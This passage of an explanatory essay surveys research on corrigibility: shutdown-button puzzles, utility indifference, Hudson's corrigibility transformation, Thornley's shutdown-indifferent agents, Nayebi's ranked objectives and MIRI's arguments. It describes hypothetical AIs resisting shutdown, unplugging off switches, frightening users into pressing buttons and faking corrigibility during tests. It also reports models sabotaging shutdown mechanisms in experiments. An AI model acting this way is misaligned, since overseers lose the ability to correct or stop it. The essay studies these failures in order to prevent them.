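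A robot with the right formula follows the advice, because the advice reveals θ. A faulty robot thinks the risky task is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky task whatever the human says. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each, so the average can't be higher than 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, however good the advice is.

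Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky task. This does not help, because the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. The order does not change its belief about θ either. By its formula, a sensible human would want it to carry on whether θ were 0 or 1, so a shutdown order is equally unlikely in both cases. The robot can explain the order only as one of the random actions it assumes people take less than 1% of the time.

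Under theorems about assistance games, a robot that departs from a human's advice does no harm on average, provided its beliefs about θ are correct given everything it has seen. The sign error breaks this condition because the robot interprets what it sees with the wrong formula. Further observation does not bring its beliefs closer to the truth, because the robot is uncertain about e and the mistake is in f.

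The human does better if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. She can then always recommend the safe task and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, which she shuts down, so she averages 0.9. But in a version where the robot can reach the risky task by a route that avoids the button, a faulty robot takes that route, and her average is negative again.

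Carey argues that designers need a shutdown button for cases in which their other assurances have failed. To get the same protection from the AI's uncertainty, they would need it to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. He would rather depend on one small, verified piece of code. An AI that checks for only some kinds of mistake is still incorrigible about the others. One earlier proposal has the robot obey for a fixed number of steps and then test how well its model predicts the human's orders. That test might expose a sign error, but not a mistake that makes no difference until later.

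### Computing the wrong procedure correctly

An AI that values the output of a procedure has the same problem. Christiano's definition relies on a mathematical model of one person's brain, and any such definition needs a rule for when her reflection ends. If the scan behind the model missed whatever makes her feel pity, the AI would try to work out what a pitiless version of her would conclude after centuries of thought. If the reflection ends after a fixed time, she might be halfway through a theory she would have abandoned a month later, and that theory would then, by definition, be what the AI should value. More computing would only bring the AI closer to these mistaken answers.

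A human warning can even help the AI pursue the mistake. Suppose 1,000 residents of the town voted, 600 on paper and 400 online, and all submitted the same ranking, with the fountain first and the car park last. A programmer's slip makes the code read the paper ballots upside down, so it counts 600 ballots for the reversed ranking and 400 for the true one, and puts the car park first. A clerk finds the slip and reports it while the AI is still working out the result. If the AI's goal is whatever the code would output, it learns from her report that the car park wins, skips a long calculation, and starts building.

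The council could instead tell the AI to follow the rule that the code's authors meant to write. The AI would then welcome the clerk's report, because the mistake would have moved from f to e and become a question of fact about what they meant. But the AI would need a rule for working out what people meant, and that rule could be wrong too. Yudkowsky points out that by default the AI resists changes to the rule by which it learns its values, just as it would resist changes to a fixed goal. Appealing to intentions still helps with typing errors, but it doesn't help in the drugging example, because the designers really did mean satisfaction when they wrote it down.

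### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky wants an AI to see itself as its programmers see it, and he calls the task of building such an AI the hard problem of corrigibility. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that would think its design may contain errors and that it is good for an outside force to correct them. If it calculated that some action would be enormously valuable, it would suspect the calculation and ask first. It would also allow that it might be wrong about what the outside force would say.

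Adding more uncertainty does not produce this attitude. Suppose the AI gives its formula a probability of 90% and an alternative 10%, and a plan is worth 100 under the formula and −50 under the alternative. The average is 85, so the AI goes ahead. In effect it now has one larger formula, which it trusts completely. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both formulas are wrong, because "something else" gives no value for the plan. Making the right formula depend on the programmers leads back to the problem of fully updated deference, and the AI might dismantle the programmers to learn what they know.

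Arbital therefore asks for a sense in which the formula could be wrong that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". The programmers would need to be able to watch and correct the AI even after it had drawn every conclusion its formula allows.

Readers of the entry wondered whether extreme pessimism would work instead, since an AI might hesitate to dismantle its programmers if it believed that almost any outcome outside a small target would be a disaster. One reader also asked whether such an AI would be limited to small steps until it knew more about the target. Small steps would help at first by giving people time to notice a mistake. But the AI would still be looking for the target that its formula describes, and it would stop being cautious once it found that target.

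The hard problem is attractive because its answer may be simple. Human values are full of detail, but the attitude of wanting correction might be the same even if aliens or another AI were building the AI. In one suggested exercise, the AI imagines that it is building a smaller AI, knowing that it is prone to mistakes itself, and decides how it would want the smaller AI to behave.

If nobody can turn the principle into mathematics, developers would have to train it into an AI and then rely on tests. According to Arbital, those tests probably could not be thorough enough, because an AI that seemed corrigible below human level might reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and do something extreme. Arbital also recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI does not want to remove, with the general principle as a second line of defence.

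### Death in Damascus

Merely telling an AI that it is unreliable doesn't work, because it can correct for any unreliability it knows about. Suppose its values are either U₂ or U₃, and it believes that its reasoning picks the wrong one 90% of the time. When its reasoning favours U₂, it should pursue U₃ instead, and it will be right 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky noticed that a puzzle from decision theory, Death in Damascus, blocks this move. A traveller must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has told her that he is waiting in the city she will choose. If she decides to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so she should flee. But if she decides to flee, Death is probably in Aleppo, so she should stay. Changing her mind doesn't help, because Death has predicted that too.

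For the AI, seeing people try to shut it down would play the role of Death's announcement. It would conclude that whatever it decides its values are will be wrong, even after it allows for this fact. Unlike the traveller, the AI can escape by shutting down. In the scoring example used earlier for Yudkowsky's argument, acting on a wrong function scores 0 and leaving matters to people scores 0.6, so an AI with this belief would let them stop it.

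Yudkowsky offered the resemblance as a direction for research, without a formal model. Some unusual decision theories can represent the puzzle, but they handle it differently, and he thought it unclear whether any could be adapted to corrigibility. The AI would also need grounds for its belief. The traveller has grounds to believe Death's announcement because Death predicts so well. The AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its values fails whenever people reach for the button, and that nothing it could learn from them would repair it. Yudkowsky asks why an AI with a definite account of how its reasoning fails would not simply take that into account and continue.

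### Accepting correction at no loss

Other researchers give the AI a reason to accept correction even if it learns nothing from being corrected. Armstrong's utility indifference compensates the AI for whatever it would lose, so the method works whether or not the AI's present goal is right.

The balance has to be exact, or the AI will try to cause or prevent a shutdown. Carey found a further weakness in a simple version, where the robot's reward for shutting down equals what it expected to earn on reaching the button. If avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, a faulty robot walks up to it and lets the human stop it. If avoiding the button slightly raises its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, the robot stays away, and the human again faces a negative average. A robot that was exactly indifferent at every moment would often have no preferred action. It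 could let the human break every tie, but then it would ask her about everything.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also bases the agent's reward on what it would have achieved without the correction. The method converts an existing goal in four steps:

1. The agent gets a free way to refuse any update to its goal, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to block one.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how well the original goal would do if it took that action and refused all updates.
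3. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward, whether it refuses or not, and cares about nothing that happens later.
4. It receives a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose a task is worth 10 under the original goal, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and people will ask the agent to stop.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Value under the converted goal |
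|---|---|---|
| Does the task and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Does the task and agrees to stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch, does the task and refuses to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch, does the task and agrees to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the agent would refuse to stop. With the converted goal, it starts the same task and stops on request.

Hudson proved that this works for every goal that does not value blocking updates for its own sake, including goals such as making paperclips or drugging humanity. Until an update arrives, an agent with the converted goal performs as well as one with the original goal, as long as the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. An extended version lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates without losing anything by it, and penalises it for creating agents that lack the same property.

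Hudson also trained agents in two small simulated grids. In one, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, some legitimately and some not. Agents with the converted goal usually disabled only the illegitimate tiles, and agents trained in four other ways almost never did so. In the other, an agent picking fruit could receive a new goal that forbade picking unripe fruit. Agents with the converted goal came closest to the intended behaviour, although agents given a large reward for accepting updates also did well.

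The design still has trouble with the robot that can reuse the button's parts. If the parts add 1.5 to the original goal, unplugging the switch and agreeing to stop is worth 10.6, so the agent unplugs the switch. People can then no longer correct it, even though it has no wish to avoid correction. Hudson notes that the method doesn't rule out blocking an update when this loses the agent nothing, and advises developers to make the update channel hard to disrupt. The method also doesn't make an agent tell people about problems or make it safe to shut down. Those qualities would have to come from the original goal, which may itself be wrong. The agent may also do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

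### Not caring how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preferences about shutdown. Such an agent has preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends when someone shuts the agent down. It chooses at random between lives of different lengths, and keeps doing so however much better one of them becomes. Utility indifference, by contrast, has to be exact, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves slightly.

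He proved that if such an agent also meets some conditions that he expects of any competent agent, it will never give anything up to make one length more likely than another. For example, if its designers mistakenly gave it the goal of making paperclips, it would allow a shutdown rather than give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown unlikely.

| What the agent does | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
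|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and it allows shutdown because that is better at both lengths. Thornley and his coauthors have trained simple agents to behave this way by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length.

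An agent that ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is shut down first is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The AI steals anyway, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid stealing, which is the purpose of this kind of design. Hudson objects that very unlikely events can strongly influence such an agent's choices, which could make it much less useful or even incorrigible.

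Max Harms raised the problem that an agent that accepts shutdown might create another that does not. Suppose it could write an ordinary paperclip maximiser in 55,000 keystrokes, or one that accepted shutdown in 99,000. It might write the ordinary one because that is quicker, and by the time people noticed, shutting down the original agent would achieve little. Thornley pointed out that his kind of agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a better chance of noticing in time. He also thought that the easiest way for an agent to make helpers would usually be to copy itself.

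### Ranked goals and a single goal

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi puts obedience above the task. The agent has five objectives: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do its task. Its score is a weighted sum of the five, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a breach of the others. For example, if waiting has a weight of 10, the task has a weight of 1, and each objective is scored between −1 and 1, acting without approval lowers the total by 20, and the task can add back at most 2.

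The agent waits regardless of what it believes about the person's reasons. In the example from Garber and colleagues where an AI did better by sometimes deleting files without asking, this agent would always ask. Nayebi proved that the design gives exact corrigibility in a single round of the off-switch game. Over many rounds, including rounds where the agent creates other agents with the same objectives, the chance of a breach has an upper bound that rises with the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning.

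He also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an agent can meet every demand for corrigibility and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the person always says no when going ahead would be worse than stopping, and that stopping is not itself harmful. No general method can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are still feasible.

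Designers still have to define waiting, truth and side effects correctly. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for deception because an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways of doing so that its definition of deception does not cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Large weights don't help, because the agent loses nothing by taking an action that the definition misses. Nayebi argues that some actions missed by one objective fall under another, so a true but misleading statement that led to irreversible harm would count as a side effect. Defining four safety objectives may also be much easier than defining everything people value. But he does not present the design as ready for today's language models, and developers would first need to find out how to teach them the objectives.

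In 2024 Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so the task would not be a goal either. The AI would care about its relationship with its principal, particularly about remaining open to the principal's correction. It would do useful work because the principal asked for it. It would have no other goals for a correction to threaten.

Harms also sees some hope for definitions that are slightly wrong. An AI that was only roughly corrigible might help its makers find and repair what was missing, and so become more corrigible, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong utility function tends to defend it. No theorem or experiment establishes this. Harms says there are also arguments that such an AI would become less corrigible. He says that people would basically have to test it, and that he would much rather nobody built superintelligent AI at present. One critic added that an AI with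 some other goal would behave the same way during testing to avoid being changed, and that current training methods can't distinguish the two.

### Why MIRI expects correction to stay hard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has set out why it doubts that any such design will survive in a very capable AI. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post, reprints its account from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's researchers reduced the problem to a button that switches an AI from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂. An AI that judges by U₁ will delete any code that swaps the functions, and one whose score depends on the press will try to cause or prevent it. MIRI's researchers also found flaws in two further solutions:

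- The programmers rescale the functions so that the AI expects the same score from both. This works until the AI has a setback, which lowers what it expects from U₁, and it then presses the button itself.
- They have the AI plan as if nobody will ever press the button. The AI then has a reason to terrify its user into pressing it after every setback.

The last and least obvious flaw is that the AI can overvalue a plan by influencing when the button is pressed. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and both are equally likely, so it is worth 5 on average. If the AI arranges for someone to press the button whenever the plan fails, the plan succeeds in every case where nobody presses it. An AI that considers only those cases will value the plan at 10.

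Workshops with a range of mathematicians produced no good solution, and MIRI concluded that the difficulty lies in planning itself. An AI is capable because it finds ways around obstacles, and its makers' safeguards are obstacles to its goals. For this reason, MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably damage one quality or the other.

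MIRI now wishes it had called this the preference-learning problem, because the problem affects any AI that lets people's answers shape its goals. As Armstrong and Yudkowsky described, such an AI has incentives to rig the answers and to stop listening once it can predict them.

Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disputed whether these puzzles apply to real AI systems. Jan Kulveit argued that the puzzles assume an agent that maximises expected utility and has goals separate from its beliefs, which doesn't describe people, companies or language models. Intelligent people, for example, change what they want when they learn more. He preferred theories in which thinking uses up resources. A defender of MIRI answered that expected utility is still the best theory available and has served economics well. Another commenter replied that the best available theory isn't necessarily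 reliable. When someone asked for a highly intelligent design that doesn't maximise expected utility and lets people switch its goals, a commenter cited Thornley's.

Another commenter said that one impossibility argument in one setting couldn't support so much confidence. He would have expected something like twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way. He also roughly estimated the effort involved, supposing that the training needed for corrigibility doubles each time the length of task that AI can handle doubles, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of training would be (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18, times as large. A share of 1% would become 18%, which a company could manage, but a share of 5% would become 90%.

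A third commenter thought he had solved the button puzzle, then realised that his idea was very close to Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known change that removes the incentive to frighten the user. He wondered why the book treats the puzzle as open. His solution handles the switch between two goals, but an indifferent AI may still take the button apart for materials. Armstrong accepted this, and Carey's robot does it.

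The evidence from existing systems is also in dispute. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, as MIRI had long predicted. A commenter replied that, in a later study, other models of similar ability mostly did not resist. He also mentioned models that had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests by Palisade Research, and said that Neel Nanda, another researcher, had found they were mainly confused about their instructions. A Palisade employee answered that confusion did not fully explain the results, because some models still sabotaged the mechanism after very explicit instructions about what took priority. Others suspected that recent models recognise such tests and adjust their behaviour.

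MIRI's argument is about AIs that could succeed in resisting people, so neither good nor bad behaviour in these tests settles whether it is right. MIRI compares the problem to testing a colleague as mock dictator of his town, where the townspeople can still beat him up, before making him dictator of a country.
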